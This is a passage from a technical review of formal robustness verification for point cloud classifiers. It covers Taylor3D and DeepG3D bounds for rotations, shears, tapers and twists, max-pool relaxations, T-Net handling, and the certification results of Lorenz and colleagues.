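With three angles, the remainder has extra terms. For a ±1° cell centred on zero, the second-order part of x for the point (1, 1, 1) is −½(β² + γ²) + αβ + αγ, in the notation of the previous section. Interval arithmetic bounds the squared terms by [−h², 0] and the product terms by [−2h², 2h²], so the band is about 5h² wide, or roughly 0.0015. This is ten times the width for one axis, and the product terms account for four fifths of it. A plain interval for the same cell is still more than 40 times wider than this band.

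### Shear, taper and twist

A shear moves x to x + θ₁z and y to y + θ₂z. Both expressions are already linear in the parameters, so the second derivatives are zero, the remainder is zero and the bounds coincide with the true coordinates. Any object that 3DCertify fails to certify under shear therefore fails because of the network or the verifier's bounds inside the network. (For images, shear is not exact, because interpolation makes the brightness nonlinear.)

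The taper in 3DCertify multiplies x and y by ½θ₁²z + θ₂z + 1. It is linear in θ₂ and quadratic in θ₁. The only nonzero second derivative of the new x-coordinate is zx, which doesn't depend on the parameters, so

R = ½zx(θ₁ − t₁)².

For the point (0.6, 0, 0.5) and parameters within ±0.2, this lies between 0 and 0.006. Taylor3D gives the best possible linear bounds here because the curve is a parabola in θ₁, and the two bounds are its tangent at the midpoint of the parameter range and the parallel line through its endpoints. Sampling more points in DeepG3D could at most reproduce these bounds. The one-parameter taper that Chu and colleagues use is linear in its parameter, so its bounds would be exact.

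A twist turns a point at height z by the angle θz. The tangent at t has slope −z(x sin(tz) + y cos(tz)) for the x-coordinate and z(x cos(tz) − y sin(tz)) for the y-coordinate. In the second of these, the appendix prints θ where t belongs, and with θ the expression would no longer be linear. Differentiating again gives the remainders

R_x = −½z²(x cos(ξz) − y sin(ξz))(θ − t)²,
R_y = −½z²(x sin(ξz) + y cos(ξz))(θ − t)².

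The width of the band for a twist has an extra factor of z² compared with a z-rotation. For the point (0.6, 0, 0.5), a twist of ±20° leaves a band 0.009 wide in x, and a z-rotation of ±20° leaves one four times as wide. Points near z = 0 have almost no error. Points near the top of a normalised cloud also have little, because a cloud inside a unit sphere is narrow there. The product z²r, where r is a point's distance from the axis, is never more than 0.385, while the corresponding factor for a z-rotation is r, which can reach 1. A twist is thus easier to enclose than a z-rotation by the same nominal angle, and is difficult mainly because it changes the object's shape.

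### Compositions

Suppose a first transformation f with parameters φ moves p to q, and a second one g with parameters ψ moves q to its final place. Taylor3D handles the pair as one function of all the parameters together. It only has to know the derivatives of the combined function, and the chain rule gives them:

- the first derivative with respect to φᵢ is Σₖ ∂g/∂qₖ · ∂qₖ/∂φᵢ;
- the second derivative with respect to φᵢ and φⱼ is Σₖ ∂g/∂qₖ · ∂²qₖ/∂φᵢ∂φⱼ + Σₖ Σₘ ∂²g/∂qₖ∂qₘ · ∂qₖ/∂φᵢ · ∂qₘ/∂φⱼ;
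- the mixed second derivative with respect to φᵢ and ψⱼ is Σₖ ∂²g/∂qₖ∂ψⱼ · ∂qₖ/∂φᵢ.

The derivatives with respect to ψ alone are those of g, evaluated at q. Lorenz and colleagues prove that the combined transformation has continuous second derivatives whenever both parts do, so Lagrange's formula still applies, and one can chain any number of transformations.

The mixed terms loosen Taylor3D's bounds. A z-rotation by a followed by a twist by b turns a point at height z by the angle a + bz. If both ranges are centred on zero, the remainder for x is −½x′(a² + 2zab + z²b²), where x′ is the moved coordinate at the unknown ξ. The bracket equals (a + zb)², so it can't be negative, but interval arithmetic bounds its three terms separately, and 2zab can be negative. For the point (0.6, 0, 0.5), a z-rotation of ±1° and a twist of ±20°, this widens the band from 0.0111 to 0.0129. Treating a + bz as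 one angle would avoid the extra width, but the general method doesn't use such shortcuts.

The loss may explain part of an odd pattern in the results of Lorenz and colleagues. The two relaxations certified the same share of objects for shear, taper and twist alone, but DeepG3D certified clearly more for twist combined with z-rotation (16.3% against 7.6% at the wider setting). For one taper combined with a z-rotation, Taylor3D certified one more object. DeepG3D can fall behind because it uses finitely many samples, and because the bounds with the smallest average gap are not always the most useful inside the network.

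### What the bounds cost

Lorenz and colleagues timed both relaxations on 64-point clouds, without splitting. A composition in the table applies the transformations in the order given.

| Transformation | Parameters | Range | Taylor3D | DeepG3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shear | 2 | ±0.03 | 0.07 ms | 228 ms |
| Taper | 2 | ±0.2 | 0.47 ms | 232 ms |
| Twist | 1 | ±20° | 0.64 ms | 211 ms |
| ZYX-rotation | 3 | ±1° | 8.87 ms | 391 ms |
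| z-rotation, twist | 2 | ±1°, ±20° | 3.21 ms | 515 ms |
| z-rotation, taper | 3 | ±1°, ±0.2 | 4.54 ms | 918 ms |
| z-rotation, taper, twist | 4 | ±1°, ±0.2, ±20° | 65 ms | 65,447 ms |

Taylor3D is 44 times faster than DeepG3D for ZYX-rotation, the smallest gap, and about 1,000 times faster for the last row. Halving the taper and twist ranges in that row halves DeepG3D's time, to 32,216 ms, but leaves Taylor3D's at 64 ms. Taylor3D evaluates the same formula whatever the range, so its running time depends only on the formula's length. Its time rises from 0.07 ms to 65 ms because four parameters give each coordinate ten distinct second derivatives, each with a long chain-rule expression.

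Both methods scale linearly with the number of points, and the difference in running time is larger for clouds the size of a LiDAR scan. For a z-rotation of 300,000 points, Taylor3D took 0.104 seconds and DeepG3D took 1,502 seconds (25 minutes). For a twist, the times were 0.266 and 1,496 seconds. Taylor3D ran on one processor thread and DeepG3D on 16, so the difference in total computation is even larger. If DeepG3D were sped up 526-fold, as Cohen and colleagues achieved for images, the z-rotation would still take about 2.9 seconds, more than 25 times as long as with Taylor3D.

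The speed of the bounds matters less for small clouds than these ratios suggest. Lorenz and colleagues propose Taylor3D for settings that need instant feedback, such as real-time applications, but DeepG3D takes only 0.2 seconds to bound a twist, compared with 56 seconds for a run through the network verifier. Speed matters more for the four-parameter composition, where DeepG3D takes longer than the verifier. The comparison at 300,000 points covers only the bounds, and the largest clouds that Lorenz and colleagues ran through a network had 2,048 points.

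### Newer bounds for 3D data

Taylor3D does not seem to have a direct successor for point clouds. Recent work on 3D motion mostly computes bounds on the images a moving camera would record. It uses the same two methods, sampling with a correction and Taylor expansion with a bounded error.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, follow the DeepG route. A homography is the map between two views of a flat surface, such as a road sign seen from two camera positions. Their method samples the camera's pose, fits linear bounds to each pixel's brightness and corrects them with a limit on the slope. The limit is harder to get than for a rotated point, because perspective divides by depth. If the camera turns by ψ, the formula for where a pixel came from has the denominator

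F cos ψ − d sin ψ,

where F is the focal length and d is the pixel's horizontal distance from the image centre. With F = 1,000 and d = 500 pixels, the denominator is zero at 63°, and near that angle no finite limit on the slope exists. A point in a cloud has no such problem, because its coordinates don't involve a division.

Durand and colleagues also take the largest of several linear functions as the lower bound and the smallest of several others as the upper bound, so the bounds can follow a curve within one cell. They report that their bounds are up to 89% faster to compute and up to 7% tighter than those of the earlier piecewise-linear method for images that they build on.

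Using smaller cells can work better than adding linear pieces to the bounds. Cohen and colleagues compared their single-line method with the earlier piecewise-linear one on digit images rotated by up to 30° in either direction. With 6° cells, the piecewise method certified 91 of 100 images and the single-line method certified 86. With 1° cells, the single-line method certified 98 and was also much faster. Smaller cells would probably work better for a point cloud rotating about one axis too, since the Taylor3D band is already so narrow at ±1°. Several pieces look more promising for three-axis rotation, where halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by eight, but the verifier would have to accept piecewise-linear bounds.

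*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also uses the Taylor approach. It works with Gaussian splat scenes, which represent a 3D scene as many coloured, semi-transparent blobs, and computes bounds that contain every image a camera could take while it shifts or turns within a given range. Moving the centres of the blobs into the camera's frame is the same problem as moving the points of a cloud. The paper passes linear bounds through that step with CROWN, a general tool for carrying such bounds through a computation.

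The Taylor expansion comes afterwards, when the renderer inverts a small matrix describing a blob's shape to find how much the blob contributes to a pixel. Direct bounds on the inverse are very loose when the matrix is nearly non-invertible. Li and colleagues instead expand the inverse around a reference, such as the midpoint of the range, and bound the remainder. They choose how many terms to keep, whereas Taylor3D always stops at the first-order term. They also had to adjust the blobs with nearly non-invertible matrices, which they found critical for keeping the bounds tight.

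Their method handles scenes of up to 750,000 blobs, so scene size isn't an obstacle to computing input bounds of this kind. Higher-order expansions could tighten Taylor3D's constants, but the products of angles would remain. However accurately one computes the remainder, two parallel linear bounds on a three-axis rotation must be far enough apart to contain the curved surface between them.

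## Deterministic proofs: carrying the bounds through the network

Once 3DCertify has linear bounds on the moved points, DeepPoly (2019) or LiRPA (2020), a generalization of CROWN, turns them into bounds on the class scores. Both go through the network layer by layer and bound each layer's outputs above and below by linear functions of its inputs. For z-rotations within ±1°, without splitting, Lorenz and colleagues certified 90 of the 92 objects (97.8%) with DeepPoly and 88 (95.7%) with LiRPA.

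### Linear layers and ReLUs

Most of PointNet consists of linear layers, which multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add up the results. Linear bounds pass through these layers with no new error. The verifier only needs to account for the sign of each weight, because a negative weight turns an input's lower bound into part of the output's upper bound. Batch normalization, which rescales the features, is also a fixed linear step after training.

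A ReLU follows each linear layer except the last and replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the bounds so far place its input y between l and u. There are three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the output is exactly y.
- If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If the range crosses zero, the upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which is u(y − l)/(u − l). The lower bound is y if u is larger than |l|, and 0 otherwise.

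*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) attributes the better results of DeepPoly and CROWN over two earlier methods to this freedom in choosing the lower line.

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *3DVerifier*, trace the bounds through a tiny network. Its inputs a and b start at 1 and 0, and each can shift by up to 1, so a lies in [0, 2] and b in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes a + b, which lies in [−1, 3], and b − a, which lies in [−3, 1]. Both ranges cross zero, so the bounds after the ReLUs are

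a + b ≤ ReLU(a + b) ≤ 0.75(a + b) + 0.75,
0 ≤ ReLU(b − a) ≤ 0.25(b − a) + 0.75.

The next layer adds the two results to give s. The upper bounds give s ≤ 0.5a + b + 1.5, which is at most 3.5, while the true maximum is 3. Plain intervals would give 3 + 1 = 4, because they add the two maxima even though the first ReLU reaches 3 only at a = 2 and the second reaches 1 only at a = 0.

In a deeper network, the verifier uses back-substitution, rewriting each bound in terms of the previous layer until only the inputs are left. For a rotating point cloud, it then replaces each coordinate with its linear bound in the angle θ. The result is a linear function of θ alone, so its largest value over the cell is at one of the two ends.

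At the output, the verifier bounds the difference between the correct class's score and the score of every other class. Bounding the scores separately would be less precise. If two scores are 5 + 10θ and 4 + 10θ for θ within ±0.1, their ranges are 4 to 6 and 3 to 5, which overlap even though the first score is always exactly 1 higher. With 40 classes, there are 39 differences to check. If all of them stay positive over the whole cell, the object's classification is certified for that cell.

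### When the check fails

Suppose that s in the small network is the score of a competing class and that the right class always scores 3.2. The label can never change, because s never exceeds 3. But the verifier's upper bound on s is 3.5, so the check fails. The bound peaks at a = 2 and b = 1, where running the network gives s = 3, so the failed check does not reveal an attack.

Splitting the range of a at 1 fixes this case. For a between 1 and 2, neither ReLU's input crosses zero, so the bounds are exact and s is at most 3. For a between 0 and 1, the same calculation as before shows that s is at most 2.67. Both limits are below 3.2, so s stays below 3.2 over the whole range, which the single-cell calculation could not prove.

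When an exact verifier cannot prove that a label is stable, it can produce an input that changes the label. However, exact verification is NP-hard, and Lorenz and colleagues consider point cloud models too complex for it.

### Why global max pooling is the weak link

Before pooling, PointNet processes every point separately, so adding points to the cloud doesn't loosen the bounds on the existing ones. Global max pooling then takes 1,024 maxima, each over all the points, whereas max-pooling layers in image networks often pool as few as four values at a time.

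For y = max(x₁, …, xₙ), DeepPoly uses the input with the highest guaranteed minimum as the lower bound, which is valid because a maximum is at least as large as each of its inputs. For the upper bound it uses a constant, the largest value that any input could reach. Because that constant does not depend on θ, the bound doesn't capture how the pooled feature changes with the angle, and later layers can't cancel changes that the features share. Lorenz and colleagues found that the average distance between DeepPoly's bounds in PointNet began to grow sharply after the max pool.

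Larger clouds probably make this worse because neighbouring points on a surface have nearly the same coordinates and so nearly the same features. Many points then have feature values close to the maximum, and the ranges of those values overlap as the object turns. The lower bound follows only one of these points, while the upper bound must cover the highest value any of them could reach.

Verifier designers had paid little attention to this step. According to *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), the max function still had no standard relaxation.

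### 3DCertify's bound for the maximum

3DCertify first checks whether one input is always larger than all the others. For example, if x₁ lies in [−1, −0.1] and x₂ in [0, 1], the maximum is exactly x₂.

If no input dominates, 3DCertify considers every possible winner. Lorenz and colleagues illustrate this with x₁ in [−1, 0.25] and x₂ in [0, 1]. Either x₁ wins and y = x₁, or x₂ wins and y = x₂. Each case is a flat piece of surface in the three-dimensional space of x₁, x₂ and y. 3DCertify computes the convex hull of the two pieces, which is the smallest convex shape that contains both. The hull has two sloping upper faces:

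y ≤ 0.2 + 0.2x₁ + x₂,
y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂.

DeepPoly needs a single upper bound, so 3DCertify keeps the face with the lower peak. The first face reaches 1.25 at x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 1, while the second never exceeds 1, so the result is

x₂ ≤ y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂.

The original DeepPoly bound is x₂ ≤ y ≤ 1. The new upper bound is tighter by 0.375 on average over the box, and it still depends on x₂. If a later layer computes y − x₂, DeepPoly's bound gives an upper limit of 1 on the difference, while the new bound gives 0.25 − 0.25x₂. This is at most 0.25, which is the true maximum of y − x₂.

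The computation needed for a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify splits the max pool's inputs into groups of up to about ten, bounds the maximum of each group, and then pools those maxima in the same way. For 16 points, it bounds the maximum of each of two groups of eight, then the maximum of those two results. With groups of eight, a cloud of 1,024 points needs 147 group maxima for each of the 1,024 features, or about 150,000 in total.

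In theory, larger groups should give tighter bounds, because they need fewer rounds of grouping and each round adds some error. Lorenz and colleagues tried groups of 4, 8 and 12 on 64-point clouds rotated by up to 3° about z. All three sizes certified 93.5% of the objects, but the average time per cloud rose from 56 to 76 to 119 seconds. Groups larger than 12 took more than three hours per cloud. At least for clouds of this size, there is no reason to use groups larger than four.

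The new bound isn't guaranteed to beat DeepPoly's, but it did at least as well on all the networks that Lorenz and colleagues tested. On an image classifier with two ordinary max-pooling layers, it certified 79.0% of images at the smallest noise level, compared with 72.8% for DeepPoly's bound.

### The effect of cloud size

Lorenz and colleagues then compared the relaxations on clouds of different sizes. They trained a separate PointNet for each size and certified z-rotations within ±3° without splitting:

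| Points | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly's max-pool bound | 95.1% | 94.0% | 91.3% | 72.2% | 51.1% | 39.3% | 28.1% |
| 3DCertify's max-pool bound | 97.5% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 81.1% | 66.7% | 49.4% | 37.1% |

A third bound, from the 2019 image verifier CNN-Cert, never certified more than 6.7%.

The new relaxation makes little difference for clouds of up to 64 points. Its largest gain is at 256 points, where it certifies 14 more of the 90 objects than DeepPoly, an increase of 15.6 percentage points. Those 14 objects are robust, and DeepPoly missed them only because its bound was too loose. It is unknown how many of the remaining 30 are also robust.

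Loose bounds at the pooling layer seem a likelier cause of the decline than differences between the networks. Each cloud size has its own network, which could explain some of the decline, but the networks for larger clouds are not obviously worse classifiers. In the point displacement tests described below, accuracy on ordinary test objects was almost the same at 64 points (85.7%) as at 256 (86.1%). Splitting ±3° into narrower cells should raise all of these figures.

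### Bounds without convex hulls

Later work replaced the convex hull with a formula. *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) proposed Ti-Lin, which picks the upper bound that leaves the smallest volume between itself and the maximum. In the two-input example, its formula gives 0.2 + 0.2x₁ + x₂, the face that 3DCertify rejected. Both faces have the same average height over the box, 0.625, so they leave the same volume, but Ti-Lin's choice allows y to reach 1.25.

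MaxLin, from Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, minimizes the peak instead. Let xᵢ be the input with the highest upper limit uᵢ, let lᵢ be its lower limit, and let uⱼ be the second-highest upper limit among the inputs. If xᵢ doesn't always win, the bound is

y ≤ uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ) · (xᵢ − lᵢ).

No other input can exceed uⱼ, so y is at most max(xᵢ, uⱼ). This is a ReLU shifted to bend at uⱼ, and the formula is again the straight line between its two ends. For the example, it gives 0.25 + 0.75x₂, the same as 3DCertify. The verifier only has to find the two highest upper limits, so it can handle all the points at once without grouping them.

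Xiao and colleagues tested MaxLin on the PointNets of 3DCertify, letting every coordinate of every point shift independently by up to 0.005:

| Points | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.7% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 32 | 54.9% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 64.6% |
| 64 | 32.6% | 40.7% | 36.1% | 47.7% |
| 128 | 4.6% | 11.4% | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| 256 | 1.1% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 4.5% |

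At 64 points, MaxLin took 36.6 seconds per object, compared with 96.0 for 3DCertify. MaxLin certified at least as many objects as the other methods at every size, but it did not stop the decline as the point clouds grew, and it only tied with 3DCertify at 256 points. At 128 points, Ti-Lin certified fewer objects than DeepPoly's constant bound, so the bound with the smallest volume at the pooling layer is not always the best for the whole network.

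These figures are for displacements, and the paper reports no PointNet results for rotations. A displacement certificate also covers small rotations, because rotating a cloud of radius 1 by θ radians moves no coordinate by more than θ. A certificate for 0.005 therefore covers rotations of up to 0.29° about any axis.

On an image network with max pooling, MaxLin also certified up to 9.1 percentage points more than α,β-CROWN and ran up to 96.5 times faster. α,β-CROWN won the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2023. It gains precision by dividing the problem into many subproblems, so a better pooling bound seems to have helped more on that network than the extra search.

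### T-Nets

The verifiers above all work on PointNet without its T-Nets. In the full network, a T-Net computes a 3 × 3 matrix from the cloud and multiplies every point by it to bring the object into a standard pose. A second T-Net does the same for the 64 features of each point. Because the T-Nets are meant to correct the pose, leaving them out could make the network less robust to rotation as well as less accurate.

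An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but a T-Net multiplies the points by a matrix that depends on the points. When the object rotates, both factors change, and the product of two linear functions of θ is not linear.

3DVerifier bounds this product with a technique from work on transformers, a type of network whose attention layers also multiply two uncertain quantities. If p lies in [l_p, u_p] and q in [l_q, u_q], then p − l_p and q − l_q can't be negative, so neither can their product. Multiplying out gives a lower bound on pq. The same argument with p − l_p and u_q − q gives an upper bound:

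l_q·p + l_p·q − l_p·l_q ≤ pq ≤ u_q·p + l_p·q − l_p·u_q.

Both bounds are linear in p and q. Mu and colleagues derive them by searching for the planes with the smallest average gap, and for each bound they find a second plane with an equally small average gap.

The error can be as large as the width of p's range times the width of q's. If a coordinate varies by 0.1 and a matrix entry by 0.2, each bound on their product can be off by up to 0.02, and each new coordinate is a sum of three such products. The matrix entries tend to have wide ranges because a T-Net contains its own global max pool.

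The small network from earlier also has a product layer, which multiplies s by a. The bounds on s are −1 and 3.5, and a lies in [0, 2]. The formulas give −a ≤ as ≤ 2s − a + 2, and replacing s with its linear upper bound in a and b turns the right-hand side into 2b + 5. The product is therefore between −2 and 7, while its true range is 0 to 6.

Back-substitution through a product has to trace both factors back to the input, which is slow if repeated for every later layer. 3DVerifier computes the product's bounds in terms of the input once and stores them. For each later layer, it back-substitutes only as far as the product and then uses the stored bounds.

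Mu and colleagues search for the largest point displacement, rather than rotation, that they can certify for each object. On a nine-layer network without T-Nets, with 64 points and max pooling, the average was 0.0051, compared with 0.0036 for 3DCertify, and each search step took 8.3 seconds, compared with 3DCertify's 51.4. An average of 0.0051 covers rotations of only about 0.29°. Attacks on the same network needed average displacements of 0.020 to 0.028, so the true limit could be up to about four times the certified one.

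The source of the extra precision is unclear. The max-pool upper bound printed in the paper is the input with the highest upper limit, which is not a valid bound. In the two-input example, it gives y ≤ x₂, which is false at x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0. If the formula means that input's upper limit, a constant, the bound is valid, but it is then the same as DeepPoly's, which is looser than 3DCertify's.

The results with T-Nets are harder to trust. For a five-layer network with 64 points and max pooling, the average certified displacement is 0.554, about 40 times the 0.0137 for the five-layer network without a T-Net. A displacement that large could move every coordinate of every point by more than half the object's radius, which should destroy most shapes. With average pooling instead, the smallest certified displacement over all objects is 0.021, but the attack succeeded on one object with a displacement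 of 0.01. If both figures refer to the same objects and the same scale, they can't both be right. The product bounds are sound, but these numbers are weak evidence of how robust a full PointNet is.

Adding a T-Net to the networks of Mu and colleagues raised training accuracy from 72.9% to 81.3%, while adding the same number of ordinary layers instead raised it only to 74.1%. The product bounds take linear bounds on the points as input, so they could in principle work with Taylor3D's output, but Mu and colleagues don't try this.

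### Training the network to be easier to verify

The other way to get more certificates is to change the network. Lorenz and colleagues compared three kinds of training, with displacements of up to 0.01 in each coordinate:

- Natural training uses only the original clouds.
- Adversarial training shifts the points in the direction that raises the network's error and trains on the shifted clouds.
- Provable training pushes a whole interval for each coordinate through the network and trains on the worst scores that these intervals allow. This is known as interval bound propagation.

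They also tried average pooling, which is linear, so DeepPoly can represent it exactly for any number of points.

| Pooling | Training | Accuracy, 64 points | Certified ratio, 64 points | Accuracy, 256 points | Certified ratio, 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Natural | 85.7% | 0.0% | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Max | Adversarial | 84.4% | 22.2% | 85.6% | 3.2% |
| Max | Provable | 77.6% | 91.4% | 79.1% | 84.7% |
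| Average | Natural | 81.9% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | Adversarial | 80.1% | 47.7% | 80.7% | 43.7% |
| Average | Provable | 72.7% | 85.3% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

Adversarial training reduces accuracy only slightly, but with max pooling its benefit nearly disappears at 256 points. The benefit remains with average pooling, so much of the lost benefit comes from the max-pool bound rather than the number of points.

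Under provable training, max pooling does better than average pooling on both measures. Lorenz and colleagues explain that the intervals used in this kind of training are less precise for average pooling. At 64 points, multiplying accuracy by certified ratio gives a rough certified accuracy of 71% for max pooling with provable training, compared with 38% for the best result from adversarial training, which uses average pooling. Ordinary accuracy is about eight points lower with provable training.

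Provable training also makes certification depend much less on cloud size. With 2,048 points and max pooling, the network reached 77.4% accuracy and a certified ratio of 94.9%. Max pooling therefore weakens certification mainly in networks that were not provably trained. These certificates are all for displacements of 0.01, which cover rotations of up to 0.57°. Lorenz and colleagues did not repeat the comparison for rotations, so the effect of provable training on the three-axis results is unknown.

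## What deterministic verification has certified

Nearly all deterministic certificates for rotated, sheared, tapered or twisted point clouds come from one set of experiments that Lorenz and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2021.

### One network and 92 objects

The classifier in these experiments is a PointNet without T-Nets, with five layers before the global max pool and three after. Lorenz and colleagues trained it on ModelNet40 with the usual preprocessing. Unless noted otherwise, the verifier is DeepPoly with the convex-hull bound for the max pool, and the clouds have 64 points. They are kept small because the certified ratio falls as clouds grow.

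The evaluation used the same 100 randomly drawn test objects throughout. The number that the network classified correctly isn't reported, but it can be worked out from the certified ratios. Two of these are 95.7% and 96.7%, and 92 is the only denominator up to 100 that can produce both, with 88 and 89 certified objects. All the other ratios for this network also fit a denominator of 92, so each correctly classified object accounts for 1.1 percentage points.

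With so few objects, the ratios are rather uncertain. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is 89% to 98% for 88 of 92 objects, and 48% to 68% for 54 of 92, the 58.7% that 3DCertify reached for three-axis rotations of ±5°. These intervals account only for the random choice of test objects. Retraining PointNet from a different random start could also change the ratios, and nobody seems to have measured by how much. Comparisons between methods are more reliable because every method was tested on the same objects.

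### Rotation

For rotations, Lorenz and colleagues split the range of each angle into 2° cells. "Refined intervals" in the table refers to the image method of Mohapatra and colleagues, extended to 3D.

| Axes | Range | Cells | Intervals | Refined intervals | DeepG3D | Taylor3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | ±20° | 20 | 70.7% | 84.8% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| z | ±60° | 60 | 54.3% | 80.4% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
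| z and x | ±5° | 25 | 6.5% | 10.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| z and x | ±10° | 100 | 3.3% | 4.3% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| x, y and z | ±2° | 8 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 72.8% | 69.6% |
| x, y and z | ±5° | 125 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

The text beside these results gives the certified ranges as ±5° for two-axis rotations and ±3° for three-axis rotations, but the table gives ±10° and ±5°. The table is probably right, since the paper's discussion later refers to a ±5° guarantee for three-axis rotations.

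Tripling the z-range from ±20° to ±60° reduces the number of certified objects by one. The extra cells are no wider than the first ones, and the network was trained on objects at every angle about z, so it is about as stable at 50° as at 0°. Covering the full circle would take only 180 cells. At 56 seconds per cell, that is 2.8 hours per object, which is slow but possible, although Chu and colleagues mark ±180° as a setting that 3DCertify cannot scale up to.

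At ±5°, 3DCertify certified 82 objects for rotation around two axes but only 54 for three. It is unknown how many of the 38 objects it did not certify for three axes could actually be misclassified. Reducing the cells to 1° would settle some of these cases, but it would require 1,000 cells and up to 15.6 hours per object.

The results for DeepG3D and Taylor3D differ in only one row, where DeepG3D certified three more objects. Both relaxations bound the input so tightly in a 2° cell that the remaining differences between them hardly matter.

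### Shear, taper, twist and combinations

In a second experiment, Lorenz and colleagues certified the other transformations and some combinations, along with small ZYX-rotations. The sizes of the ranges are hard to compare because one is a slope and another an angle, so the last column gives the furthest the example point (0.6, 0, 0.5) can move within each.

| Transformation | Range | Taylor3D | DeepG3D | Furthest move |
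|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZYX-rotation | ±1° | 73.9% | 73.9% | 0.024 |
| ZYX-rotation | ±1.5° | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.035 |
| Shear | ±0.02 | 93.5% | 93.5% | 0.014 |
| Shear | ±0.03 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 0.021 |
| Taper | ±0.1 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 0.032 |
| Taper | ±0.2 | 28.3% | 28.3% | 0.066 |
| Twist | ±10° | 76.1% | 76.1% | 0.052 |
| Twist | ±20° | 23.9% | 23.9% | 0.105 |
| z-rotation, twist | ±1°, ±10° | 57.6% | 60.9% | 0.063 |
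| z-rotation, twist | ±1°, ±20° | 7.6% | 16.3% | 0.115 |
| z-rotation, taper | ±1°, ±0.1 | 69.6% | 68.5% | 0.033 |
| z-rotation, taper | ±1°, ±0.2 | 20.7% | 20.7% | 0.067 |
| z-rotation, taper, twist | ±1°, ±0.1, ±10° | 20.7% | 20.7% | 0.072 |
| z-rotation, taper, twist | ±1°, ±0.2, ±20° | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.138 |

The certified ratios fall sharply as the ranges widen. Increasing the rotation range from ±1° to ±1.5° on three axes cuts the number of certified objects from 68 to 8, and doubling the twist range cuts it from 70 to 22.

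The paper does not state whether these ranges were split, but the results strongly suggest that they were not. Taylor3D certified 64 objects for ZYX-rotations of ±2° with 2° cells, but only 8 for the narrower range of ±1.5°. The running times also fit this explanation. Splitting into 2° cells would give eight cells for ±1.5° and one for ±1°, yet DeepG3D took 405 milliseconds for ±1.5° and 391 for ±1°. Taylor3D's times also barely change between the narrow and wide rows of any transformation.

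If so, we can infer little about the network from the drop at ±1.5°. A certificate for ±2° also covers ±1.5°, so the 67 objects that DeepG3D certified at ±2° keep their labels throughout the smaller range. Without splitting, 3DCertify proved this for 8 objects. At least 59 of the 84 objects it failed on were therefore robust at ±1.5°, but its bounds were too loose to prove it.

Adding a small rotation also makes combinations of transformations much harder to certify. 3DCertify certified 90 of the 92 objects for a z-rotation of ±1° alone. Adding the same rotation before a twist of ±10° reduced the number of objects Taylor3D certified from 70 to 53, and adding a taper between the two reduced it to 19. The label may well change for some of the uncertified objects, but the verifier also has to cover more parameters with a single cell.

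### Where the precision goes

3DCertify certified 86 objects under shearing at ±0.02 but only 65 at ±0.03. The input bounds for a shear are exact, so better input bounds could not recover any of the 21 lost objects. For those objects, either the network's prediction really changes or the bounds inside the network are too loose.

Widening the range by half can hurt the results this much because the error inside the network grows faster than the range. Suppose the input to a ReLU is 0.02 for the original cloud and changes by θ₁ under the shear. For θ₁ within ±0.02, the input never falls below zero, so the verifier treats the ReLU exactly. For θ₁ within ±0.03, the input ranges from −0.01 to 0.05, and the verifier's upper line lies up to 0.008 above the true output. A wider range therefore makes the verifier approximate some ReLUs it had treated exactly and loosens its bounds on others, and these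 errors add up in later layers. At the max pool, more points could also supply the maximum for each feature.

Shear could also help distinguish between the two explanations. Halving the ±0.03 range for both parameters gives four cells, each narrower than the ±0.02 range certified for 86 objects. Any object newly certified this way must have been lost inside the network. At 56 seconds per cell, the test would take under four minutes per object, but Lorenz and colleagues do not report running it. Splitting would probably recover most of the 21 lost objects, since it helps with rotation.

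Much the same is true of tapers, because Taylor3D's bounds are already the best possible linear ones. The case of twists is less clear. At ±20°, the input bounds for the example point leave a band 0.009 wide in x, or about 0.0045 either side of its middle. Slack of this size can matter: when Xiao and colleagues let every coordinate shift independently by 0.005 on a 64-point PointNet from the same project, 3DCertify's certified ratio was only 40.7%. Splitting would shrink both kinds of error. Two cells would cover a twist of ±20°, each as wide as the ±10° range that 3DCertify certified for 76.1% of objects. The published figures for shear, taper and twist are therefore probably well below what the same verifier could prove on the same network with a few more minutes of computation.

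### Labelling parts

Lorenz and colleagues also certified part segmentation, using a version of PointNet that they trained on 64-point clouds from ShapeNet-Part. Its predicted parts overlapped the true ones with an IoU of 0.82. (IoU, intersection over union, is the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together.)

The network has to combine features of each point with features of the whole object. It pools 128 features over all points, copies the result to each point, and joins it to that point's features from three earlier layers, giving 576 numbers per point. DeepPoly could not handle layers that take input from several earlier ones, so Lorenz and colleagues wrote new relaxations for the copying and joining steps.

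They certified z-rotations with 5° cells and counted the correctly labelled points whose label could not change:

| Bounds | Points certified, ±5° | Points certified, ±10° |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor3D | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| DeepG3D | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| Refined intervals | 50.5% | 46.5% |
| Intervals | 44.1% | 32.2% |

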